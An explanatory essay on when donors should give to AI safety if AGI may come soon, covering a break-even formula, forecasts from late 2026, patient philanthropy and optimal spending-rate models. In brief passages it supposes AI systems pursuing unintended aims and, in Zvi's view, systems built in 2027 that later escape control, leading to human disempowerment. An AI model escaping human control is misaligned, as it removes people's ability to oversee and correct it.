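# When to Give to AI Safety if Advanced AI May Come Soon

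## The choice a donor faces and why AI timelines matter to it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing large-scale harm, either by pursuing aims that nobody intended or through human misuse. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, though authors disagree about the exact definition. AI companies and governments pay for some of the work, and private donors pay for much of the rest. The largest of these private funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

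Smaller donors have to choose when to give as well as where. Investments usually grow, so a donor who waits may have more to give, but if AGI arrives first the gift may come too late to change anything. This matters most to people with short timelines, who think AGI is likely within a few years, roughly by the early 2030s. One of them, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge (a public promise to donate a share of one's income), argued for giving soon in an online discussion, *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, comes soon and goes horribly, the donor will not be around to help anyone in 2040. If it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly. ScienceMon meant this as a reason to give quickly to global health. Donors to AI safety have a further reason to hurry, because their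 gifts might affect which of the two futures comes about.

### What the money pays for

Donations to AI safety mostly fund technical research, policy work and training. Technical researchers study how AI models arrive at their outputs, look for ways to make models reliably do what their developers intend, and test models for dangerous abilities. Policy workers draft rules, advise officials and try to show governments what very fast progress could look like. The AI Futures Project, for example, writes detailed scenarios of the coming years and runs tabletop exercises on them with people from universities, technology and public policy. According to the wiki entry *AI Futures Project*, it has a small research staff and is funded entirely by donations and grants. Training money pays for courses, stipends and fellowships for newcomers to the field. The category has no fixed boundary, and in a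 reply to ScienceMon, Jackson Wagner also included efforts to ease international tension over AI and new democratic mechanisms that would leave ordinary people a say in what follows. Most of this money pays for people's time, so a donation can take months or years to produce results.

### The options

Someone with savings and a salary can give now. The main alternative is investing to give, which means investing money with the firm plan of donating it and its returns later. Some donors would do this for a very long time because they think future giving counts for nearly as much as present giving. This approach is called patient philanthropy. Large foundations face the same choice when they set a spending rate, the share of their wealth they give away each year.

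A donor who invests may choose shares in AI companies, either in the hope of a high return or for mission hedging, which means holding assets that rise in value when the problem gets worse, so that the donor has more to give when gifts matter most. Employees of AI companies often hold such shares already. They may have little choice about timing, because a company that lists on the stock market usually imposes a lock-up, a period when insiders may not sell or transfer their shares.

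Other donors give earlier than they had planned. A person who plans to give a tenth of their salary every year can give the next ten years' donations out of savings today and then nothing until 2037. A person without the savings can borrow the money, give it away and repay the loan from salary. Donors who invest now to give later can also borrow. This is called leverage, and investing the borrowed money multiplies both gains and losses.

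### The break-even rule

All of these options turn on how a dollar today compares with what the same dollar could do later. Waiting T years beats giving now when

(1 + r)^T × q × v × k > 1

- r is the yearly return on the invested money.
- q is the chance that money can still matter after T years.
- v is the value of a later dollar relative to one today.
- k is the chance that the donor still gives.

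Suppose a dollar given today does one unit of good. If the donor instead invests it for T years at an annual return of r, it grows to (1 + r)^T dollars. The donor follows through and gives the money with probability k. If they do, it arrives in time to help with probability q, and each dollar that arrives in time does v units of good. The expected good from waiting is therefore kqv(1 + r)^T, compared with 1 from giving now. A donor considering a loan can use the same formula with the interest rate in place of r, and a result below 1 favours borrowing.

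Of the four quantities, v depends on the most factors. It compares marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar, not the average dollar. That depends on diminishing returns (η), or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as total spending rises, and on absorptive capacity, the amount that organisations can spend well within a given time. It also depends on other donors. If Coefficient Giving would have funded a project anyway, a small gift to that project does little, which economists call crowding out. And v can fall if a lot of new money reaches the field in the meantime, for instance from Anthropic staff who sell shares after the company's stock market listing. Some donors also apply a discount rate (δ), a yearly rate at which later good counts for less for reasons other than the arrival of AGI, and they can include it in v.

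The main threat to k is value drift, a change in values or priorities that keeps a person from carrying out an earlier plan to give. A donor can partly guard against this with a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account that takes a tax-deductible gift now and pays charities later at the donor's suggestion.

Suppose a donor waits four years, with q = 0.6, v = 0.5 and k = 0.8. The product of the three values is 0.24, so the money has to grow more than fourfold for waiting to be better than giving now.

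| Yearly return | $1 after four years | Product with q = 0.6 | Lowest q at which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1.31 | 0.31 | none |
| 25% | $2.44 | 0.59 | none |
| 43% | $4.18 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 60% | $6.55 | 1.57 | 0.38 |

At a return of 25 percent a year, the product is about 0.59 and the donor should give now. At 60 percent, it is about 1.57 and the donor should wait. The two options are equally good at about 43 percent, far above what a broad stock market fund has returned over long periods. The last column shows the value of q at which the better choice changes, with v and k held fixed. At a return of 25 percent there is no such value, because the product would reach only 0.98 even if money were certain to matter in four years.

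The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured q or v, and k differs from person to person. Multiplying the four quantities also treats them as independent, which they are not. If an AI share returns 60 percent a year for four years, AI progress has most likely been very fast, and money may soon stop mattering. Multiplying an average r by an average q therefore makes waiting look better than it is. Mission hedgers reply that a dollar may also buy more then, so that v rises while q falls. Either way, the simple product fails once a donor holds AI shares, though it remains a good place to start.

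### Where AGI forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The value of q depends heavily on when AGI arrives, and some influential forecasts of that date moved sharply in the autumn of 2026. The largest cause was a 5 November report from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they found AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how solid the estimate is.

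Five days later, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is the milestone closest to AGI in the usual sense. They worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that many years of progress happen in a few.

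The change was abrupt. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for an earlier milestone, AI that replaces a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before. At that point even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report.

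Lifland and colleagues estimated their new dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending companies' self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. Their fuller model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These dates are close, but much of the input comes from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause by companies or governments would push the dates back.

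Other readers of the same report changed their views less. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would find it surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The sceptic Ramez Naam rejects the method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that the length of real research task an AI can finish at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released equally detailed figures. The alarmed forecast therefore relies mainly on Anthropic's partly secret record, while the sceptical one relies on records from OpenAI and Google, and outsiders cannot yet compare the two.

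Forecasting platforms and expert panels give later dates. On 26 October, before METR's report, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. The middle half of forecasts for the general system ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In a June copy of the Metaculus list, the median for the weakly general system was 23 June 2028, so that forecast moved more than nine months earlier in about four months.

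The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and members of the public. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, gives the panel's median year for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Lee summarizes the panel's definition of AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecast also predates METR's report.

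Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from definitions. A December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts shows how large that part can be. The 1,580 respondents, all researchers who had published at leading AI venues, gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year difference.

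Track records give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis cut his estimate of the time to AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. Inc. Russia reported in late November that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. However, accuracy about 18 months of progress is weaker evidence about AGI itself, and leaders of AI companies have a commercial interest in short timelines.

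### From a forecast to a value for q

If money stopped mattering on the day AGI arrived, q would be the chance that AGI has not arrived after T years. If h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year when it has not yet arrived, and h is constant, then q is (1 − h)^T. The q of 0.6 in the example corresponds to an h of about 12 percent. The Metaculus median of late 2030 implies a q of about 0.5 for a wait of four years. The forecast of Lifland and colleagues implies a q between 0.35 and 0.65 for a wait until the start of 2028, and a lower q for a wait until the end of 2030. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a far higher q.

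These differences matter only at some rates of return. In the example at 60 percent a year, waiting is better when q exceeds 0.38, so a donor who trusts Metaculus should wait and a donor who trusts the AI Futures Project's shortest timelines should give now. At 25 percent, the donor should give now whichever forecast is right, because the return doesn't make up for a later dollar doing half as much good. If v is 1, forecasts matter even at 25 percent, and the threshold is a q of about 0.51, close to the value that the Metaculus median implies.

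Money could still matter after AGI arrives, however. People who replied to ScienceMon disagreed about this. Caleb Maresca thought that AI might displace almost all human labour and so make capital more valuable, with billions of people in need and savers able to help them. Tristan Cook guessed that money would most likely be useless, since he thought the most likely outcome was human extinction or disempowerment, and he expected most good outcomes to leave a world unlike the present one. Wagner, whose view fell between theirs, expected a transition in which AI transforms the economy while ordinary people can still influence the outcome. Donors would then have more money and a clearer view of what needs doing, but everyone else would have recognised AI's importance too. Many writers call the months or years just before and during the arrival of AGI "crunch time" because they think decisions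 matter most then.

Zvi distinguishes the arrival of a given AI system from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how events play out. That point matters more to an AI safety donor than the arrival of AGI. It could come before AGI, if companies build systems in 2027 that later escape control, or years after AGI, if the transition is slow. Zvi also warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. This is a reason for the field as a whole to spend a good deal now and save some money for later. It is less of a reason for one small donor to do both, because r, q, v and k are about the same for every dollar of a small gift. If the product is below 1 for the first dollar, it is also below 1 for the last.

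## The case for investing first and giving later

The break-even rule compares giving today with giving on one later date. Patient philanthropists make the same comparison across decades or centuries, over which compound growth outweighs almost everything else. The standard example appears in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, an 80,000 Hours interview with an Oxford economist whose papers shaped the recent debate. In it, $1,000 invested at 5 percent a year grows to $17 million after two hundred years.

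Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, opens its report *Investing to give* (2020) with Benjamin Franklin's will. Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to invest for two hundred years and then spend. By 1990 Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia had $2.3 million, so results can differ a good deal even when the plan is followed.

### Why other people's impatience matters

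Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. Economists call the yearly rate at which someone discounts later benefits the pure rate of time preference. Impatient people save only if they earn interest. A donor who cares equally about people in every year earns the same interest but doesn't need it as compensation for waiting.

Suppose households value benefits 2 percent less for each year of delay, their incomes grow by 2 percent a year, and each 1 percent rise in income makes an extra dollar worth 1 percent less to them. They will then save only if they earn a return of about 4 percent. A donor who wants to help them gains 4 percent by waiting a year but loses 2 percent because they will be richer by then. The remaining 2 percent equals their impatience, so the donor would gain nothing by waiting if the households were not impatient.

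Founders Pledge also argues that if nearly everyone favours the present, humanity probably spends too much on it, and a patient donor who invests helps to correct the balance. Economists dispute how impatient people are, although most accept some positive rate of time preference. Donors differ too. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. Of the 377 who answered a question on time preference, 44 percent gave a rate of zero and 10 percent gave a rate of 5 percent a year or more.

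A donor could also give now and let the recipients invest the money. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives the example of donating $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. If they put it in an index fund that grew by 7 percent a year, it would be worth $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend the money now, a donor who invests it for their descendants is overruling them. This objection has less force in AI safety, where most of the people who would benefit never receive the money and so cannot choose when to spend it. Still, a safety organisation can keep a reserve as easily as a donor can.

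### The best constant spending rate

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (Dickens, 2020) traces the usual model of how much a patient donor should give each year to the economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 work and credits Trammell with its present form. The model has one spender with a fixed budget, a constant return r and a constant discount rate δ. Spending x a year does good at the rate x^(1 − η)/(1 − η), or ln x when η = 1, so raising x by 1 percent makes the next dollar do about η percent less good.

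On the best schedule, no dollar would do more good if the donor moved it to another year. A dollar held back for a year grows by r and loses δ to discounting. If yearly spending grows at a rate g, the dollar also loses ηg, because it arrives when there is more spending already. Gains and losses balance when r = δ + ηg, so the best growth rate of spending is g = (r − δ)/η. To give away a constant share of the fund every year, the donor needs the fund to grow at g as well. The fund grows at r minus the share spent, so

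spending rate = r − (r − δ)/η = (δ − (1 − η)r)/η

Suppose investments return 5 percent a year (r) and the donor's discount rate is 1 percent (δ). If η, which measures how quickly the returns to giving diminish, is 1, the donor should give away 1 percent of the fund each year and let it grow by 4 percent. If η is 1.5, the donor should give about 2.3 percent a year.

| η | r = 5%, δ = 1% | r = 5%, δ = 3% | r = 7%, δ = 1% |
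|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3% | 1% | −5% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 2.5% | −0.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 4% |

A higher return makes each saved dollar buy more later, which favours waiting, but it also makes the donor richer later, which favours spending more now. At η = 1 these effects cancel and the best spending rate depends only on δ. A higher return lowers that rate when η is below 1 and raises it when η is above 1.

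In practice, a zero or negative rate in the table means giving nothing until an assumption changes, for instance because returns fall or a deadline comes into view. With r = 5% and δ = 1%, the rate is zero at η = 0.8 and negative below it. At these values, extra spending loses effectiveness so slowly that any planned gift would do more good if the donor postponed it again and let the money grow. But a donor who postpones forever does no good, so Trammell finds that no best schedule exists in this case. A yearly chance of AGI acts much like a higher δ, and the next section shows how much higher.

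The formula applies to someone who controls all the spending on a cause. An individual donor's gifts are too small to change g, which is now the growth of everyone's spending, so the donor should wait if r is greater than δ + ηg and give otherwise. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) also considers how other funders may change their own schedules in response.

### Founders Pledge's estimate and its fund

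Founders Pledge tried to quantify the choice using a fictional member, Mary, who has $1 million and wants the greatest expected effect on the long-run future. She can give it now, or let a fund invest it in a stock index for ten years and then give it to the best opportunity Founders Pledge can find. The model multiplies three factors: the growth of the money, the chance that it still goes to high-impact work, and the change in how much good the best opportunities do per dollar. These correspond roughly to (1 + r)^T, k and v in the break-even rule.

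Founders Pledge estimated a 70 percent chance that Mary does more good by investing first. In its estimate, she does nine times as much good on average, with a 90 percent interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times as much. The 70 percent chance comes mainly from stock market returns, since an index investor has typically doubled their money in a decade, before inflation. The ninefold average comes mainly from learning, because many, though not all, of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a meaningful chance that new knowledge would make the best opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective within a decade. Founders Pledge warned about the survey's method and sample.

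For donors who want to help people alive today, the average was lower, at 2.1 times, and the chance that investing does better was also lower, at 50 percent. Founders Pledge thinks this is probably because researchers have studied such giving for a long time, so there is less left to learn.

The three factors leave out q, the chance that the money arrives in time. Mary's decade ends in 2030, and the Metaculus forecast implies a q of about 0.5 for a wait until then. That reduces the full estimate from nine to 4.5, so she should still wait. Without the learning, her money only doubles, and a q of 0.5 cancels the gain. The estimate therefore depends more on learning than on compound interest. Founders Pledge counted only what the field would learn whether or not Mary gave. That is reasonable for one donor, but somebody has to pay for the research, and there will be less of it if many donors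 follow the same advice.

Founders Pledge would not confidently claim that investing beats giving now, and it thought its advice was less valid for budgets above $100 million. It made an exception for "investment-like" gifts, which increase the money or people available later, for example by persuading others with similar values to save. Such gifts might grow as fast as shares.

Founders Pledge opened a fund for investing now and giving later in November 2021, with $1 million from early supporters (*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). It plans to make large grants only in an extraordinary time or when an extraordinary opportunity appears, a strategy Founders Pledge calls "watch then pounce". Until then, the money is in a global stock index fund, which is a reasonable choice even for a very patient donor. In *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, Dickens argues that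 a low discount rate justifies holdings only slightly riskier or less liquid than those other investors choose.

Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) reports that the fund had grown £1.52 million in donations to £1.99 million by its third birthday. It had made three grants, the largest for $2,600. Founders Pledge then hoped the fund would reach $10 million within a couple of years. Its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page now gives a balance of about $3.2 million.

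### Is the present unusually influential?

Compound growth is a weak reason to wait if the present offers chances to do good that will not come again. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, thinks the present probably does not offer such chances. His 2020 paper *Are we living at the hinge of history?* defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. By this definition, a person may live at a turning point and still have little influence because they don't know what to do.

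MacAskill's main argument starts from how many people there may be. If humanity survives and settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may still be to come. Without any further evidence, a person's chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that to 10 percent would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial with a statistically significant result (p = 0.05) provides a factor of about three. He thinks that if someone seems to live at the most important moment ever, faulty reasoning is the more likely explanation.

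He also argues that an educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have done better to pass their money on to us. That person believed in witches who summoned storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and held moral views that people now reject. Similarly, we should expect later generations to know more than we do, and so to spend money better.

MacAskill takes some evidence on the other side seriously, above all the present speed of economic growth. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, and the present period is unusual. He thinks this may place the most influential people within the next few thousand years, but that it does not single out people alive now. In his 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*,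 he put his credence that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and called the range very unstable.

Toby Ord, a fellow philosopher who estimates a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century in his book *The Precipice*, replied under the post. He thought its conclusion depended mostly on the starting probability, which he considered wrong. An event that settles the future, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of some group's values, can happen only once, so earlier centuries are more likely to contain it than later ones. Ord used a rule from the mathematician Laplace, under which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. But because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive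 now, counting in lifetimes instead of years raises the chance to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on the variant Ord prefers. He thought ordinary evidence could easily raise that above 10 percent.

MacAskill replied that Ord was estimating the chance that a decisive event happens this century, whereas MacAskill was asking whether people alive now are best placed to affect the future. A decisive event might come soon and still be beyond anyone's power to change. He also argued that for three people in a row, Laplace's rule gives chances of being the most influential that add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one. The rule's results depend heavily on whether one starts counting at the origin of humans, mammals or industry. Ord agreed that the rule should not apply to every superlative, but objected that MacAskill's method left almost no chance of extinction or lock-in during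 the next century. Another commenter noted that a method like MacAskill's would have given very low odds to the first ten thousand years of farming leading to the modern world. Someone else replied that under Ord's rule, such events would have been expected much sooner than they came.

Much of this dispute matters little to a donor choosing between 2026 and 2030. Some philosophers expect AGI to determine the course of the future, and if they are right, the only later dates that matter are the few before it arrives. With five candidate years, the chance that this year is the best one to give is one in five before considering other evidence. Even when MacAskill compares the present with only the next thousand years, he thinks it unlikely that we have the most influence. But his reasons are that knowledge accumulates and morality progresses, and there is much less time for either in four years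 than in a thousand.

### Losses, other donors and missed chances

Governments can seize an endowment, and trustees can lose or misuse one. These risks look small beside the 17,000-fold gain from two centuries of 5 percent returns, but they matter more if the goal is to increase the fund's share of the world economy. MacAskill calculates that this share would grow only sevenfold over the same period if returns exceeded economic growth by one percentage point. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing everything would cancel that gain. In the spending formula, such a risk adds to δ, and at η = 1 it would double the best spending rate from 1 to 2 percent.

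The size of the risk is unclear. In an online exchange, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a critic of long-term funds pointed to the failure of many past endowments, including waqfs, the charitable endowments of the Islamic world. Trammell replied that the founders of many of these endowments may never have meant them to last. Founders Pledge thought that a well-designed fund could avoid most of these losses, for instance by legally binding itself to spend on charity, but a person who simply intends to give later has no such protection.

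Growth in other people's giving is a more immediate problem. Benjamin Todd estimated that funding in effective altruism grew by about 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. If spending on a cause grew that fast, a small donor with η = 1 and δ = 1% would need a return of about 38 percent a year to justify waiting. Learning can offset part of this, and Founders Pledge's experts expected it to outweigh the effect of new donors. Nobody has good figures for AI safety. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* supports waiting but acknowledges that there is no simple model or finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

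Donors who invest can also miss opportunities that don't last. MacAskill gives the example of smallpox eradication, which was enormously cost-effective in the 1970s. He doubts that donors could have recognised this in advance. The same doubt applies to watching and pouncing, because a fund that waits for an extraordinary opportunity has to recognise it in time.

The case for patience led to low spending rates in practice as well as in theory. Todd in 2021 and MacAskill in 2022 put the right rate at just over 1 percent a year. If a funder had spent 1 percent a year from 2021 and earned a 5 percent annual return, and AGI arrived at the end of 2030, the funder would have given away about 12 percent of the original amount and would still hold almost one and a half times the original amount. The plan would have worked only if the remaining money could still do good by then.

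### What the case assumes about AGI

Patient philanthropy works only if AGI is a long way off or donations still matter after it arrives. Trammell's model has no final date, and Founders Pledge estimates that the largest gains come from a decade of learning. MacAskill did consider AI, but he gave his low starting probability as a reason to doubt that AGI would settle the whole future. In his chapter, last updated in July 2022, he objected that the case for such a turning point rested on informal arguments, with no data and, in general, no extrapolated trends. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project now have trends to extrapolate, but these are much better evidence about when AGI may arrive than about whether its arrival would end people's power to shape what follows. They therefore weaken the expectation of a long wait more than they weaken MacAskill's doubt.

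In 2024 Founders Pledge partly changed its advice, acknowledging that experts now expected advanced AI sooner and that some donors were reconsidering whether to wait. It still saw a strong case for investing to give, but advised donors who thought AI was more urgent to split their money between the patient fund and gifts to immediate work. That advice suits someone managing many people's money better than it suits a small donor.

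The fund has not treated recent AI progress as the extraordinary moment it was saving for. In September 2025 it granted $5,393 to METR, less than 0.2 percent of its current balance, and Founders Pledge described 2025 as "a quiet year". Giving What We Can no longer recommends the fund, but its *Founders Pledge: Patient Philanthropy Fund* attributes this to a change in how it selects recommendations, so the removal doesn't reflect a judgment on patient giving. Trammell, who sits on the fund's management committee, was still defending patient donors in August 2024, when he argued that a legal minimum on yearly payouts could cost some of them almost as much as confiscation.

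## How the expected date of AGI changes the best spending rate

The spending formula for patient donors has no end date. A donor who expects AGI can add one by supposing that AGI arrives with the same chance h every year, and that money does no further good afterwards. A dollar held back for a year then runs an extra risk h of coming too late, so h joins δ in the formula, and the share of the fund to give away each year becomes

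spending rate = (δ + h − (1 − η)r)/η

Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within four years, roughly the Metaculus median. The formula uses continuous time, so the hazard rate h is ln 2 divided by four, or about 17 percent per year. With a discount rate δ of 1 percent, δ + h is about 18 percent, compared with 1 percent for a donor who ignores AGI.

| η | r = 8% | r = 30% | r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
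| 0.5 | 28% | 6% | −24% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| 2 | 13% | 24% | 39% |

Broad stock funds have returned close to 8 percent in the past. In the 8 percent column, the best spending rate ranges from 13 to 28 percent, so the donor should spend quickly whatever η is, and the rate depends mostly on the date of AGI. At a return of 60 percent, which some holders of AI shares hope for, the best rate ranges from 0 to 39 percent, depending on η. That makes the rate hard to choose, because nobody has a good measurement of η for AI safety.

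With η = 1 and a return of 8 percent, a donor with a $1 million fund starts by giving at a rate of $180,000 a year, which falls by about 10 percent a year as the fund shrinks. After four years the donor has given away about $590,000 and still holds about $670,000, which is wasted if AGI arrives that day. The donor accepts this risk because AGI may well come later and spending the whole fund in one year would run into diminishing returns.

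Other forecasts give very different rates. With η = 1, the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 implies giving away about 4 percent a year. The AI Futures Project gives a range of probabilities for AGI by the end of 2027. A 50 percent chance of AGI within one year, which is in the middle of that range, implies giving away about 70 percent a year.

A constant h is also a simplification. The Metaculus quartiles imply a yearly chance of AGI of about 20 percent until early 2028, 15 percent from then until late 2030, and 12 percent after that. The expected remaining wait therefore gets longer as years pass without AGI. Allowing for this lowers the best starting spending rate at η = 1 from 18 to about 15 percent.

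The small donor's test changes in the same way, so waiting is better if r is greater than δ + h + ηg, where g is the growth rate of everyone's spending. With the four-year median, the investment has to return more than 18 percent a year if everyone else's spending stays flat. If their spending grows by 10 percent a year and η = 1, the investment has to return more than 28 percent.

### An early model that valued leftover money

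The formula treats money left over when AGI arrives as worthless. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model by Dickens in which leftover money has value. In this model, a single group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research will make it safe. Everyone dies if the group hasn't funded enough research by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise, the group benefits from its leftover money, with diminishing returns.

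With a median AGI date around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3 percent a year in the decades around that date. With a median a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1 percent a year after that. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate was 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent afterwards. The formula with h gives about 8 percent for a ten-year median at η = 1.

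These rates are low in large part because the model gives value to leftover money. An earlier draft gave it none, and the best plan then spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes the whole fund at once. Dickens changed the assumption because he thought it made the question trivial, since a donor whose money has only one use should obviously spend a lot on it. The current model also handles short timelines poorly. Its donor decides only once a decade, so they can't respond to a median AGI date four years away, and the model assumes that money becomes research instantly at any scale. Dickens called it a toy model and claimed only that it supports the intuition that donors should spend faster if AGI is nearer.

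### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to work out how the best spending rate depends on when AGI is expected. It models one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can save, pay for research, or pay for influence over the people who build AGI, for instance through policy work or personal contacts. Cook and Corlouer also published the code so that readers could enter their own guesses.

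Let M be the funder's money, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence. The funder spends x a year on research and y a year on influence. With the values that Cook and Corlouer chose, the three stocks change over time as follows:

- dM/dt = rM − x − y
- dR/dt = x^a − 0.03R
- dI/dt = c(t) × y^b × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The exponents a and b measure how well extra spending turns into results. Cook and Corlouer call both of them η, but a higher value of their η means weaker diminishing returns, the reverse of η in the spending formula. They guess a = 0.3 for research, so doubling the research budget produces only 23 percent more research a year. They guess b = 0.2 for influence, so doubling that budget produces 15 percent more. These values correspond to η = 0.7 and η = 0.8 in the spending formula.

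Research loses 3 percent of its value a year, while influence halves in less than three years unless the funder keeps paying for it. Influence also gets more expensive as companies and governments compete for it, which c(t) captures. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that a dollar will eventually buy 2 percent as much. The factor I^0.3 helps the funder, because people who are already trusted find it easier to gain more trust.

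Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1, a funder could succeed with research alone. When ρ is very negative, whichever stock is scarcer limits the result. Cook and Corlouer chose ρ = 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but can't be solved without influencing AI developers.

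The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives at time t, is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

When preparedness is low, more of it barely helps. Around S₀ the curve is steep, and once preparedness is high there is little left to gain. The user sets the steepness l and the chance of success if AGI arrived today. The funder then maximises the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability p(t) and discounted at δ, which Cook and Corlouer put at 2 percent:

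U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−δt) dt

Users can also add a warning period, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder then learns that AGI is, say, six months away and can spend part of the remaining money before it arrives.

To find the best path of spending over decades, Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for steering a system over time. The method gives each stock a value at every moment, equal to the gain in U from having one more unit of it then. On the best path, a dollar is worth the same whether the funder saves it or spends it on research or influence, since otherwise moving money between these uses would do more good. The value of a dollar falls at the rate r, because a dollar that comes earlier has longer to grow. The value of a unit of research tends to fall as possible AGI dates go by, since research can't help on a date that has passed.

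The funder knows how much money, research and influence it has at the start. By the end of the period, no money should remain, and extra research and influence should have no value. A numerical solver looks for a spending path that meets these starting and ending conditions, but it can find one that is only better than similar paths, so Cook and Corlouer can't guarantee that theirs is the best.

The formula with h is the special case of this model without influence or warnings, where research lasts forever, the chance of success rises linearly with research, and h is constant. The best spending rate is then the constant rate given by the formula, with η = 1 − a.

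### What the model gives

The table shows the best average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of making it go well, and assumed no warning.

| Difficulty (chance of success had AGI come in 2022) | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
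| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Every rate is higher than what funders were spending at the time, which Cook and Corlouer estimated at 3 percent or less. In each case, roughly half the money goes to research and half to influence.

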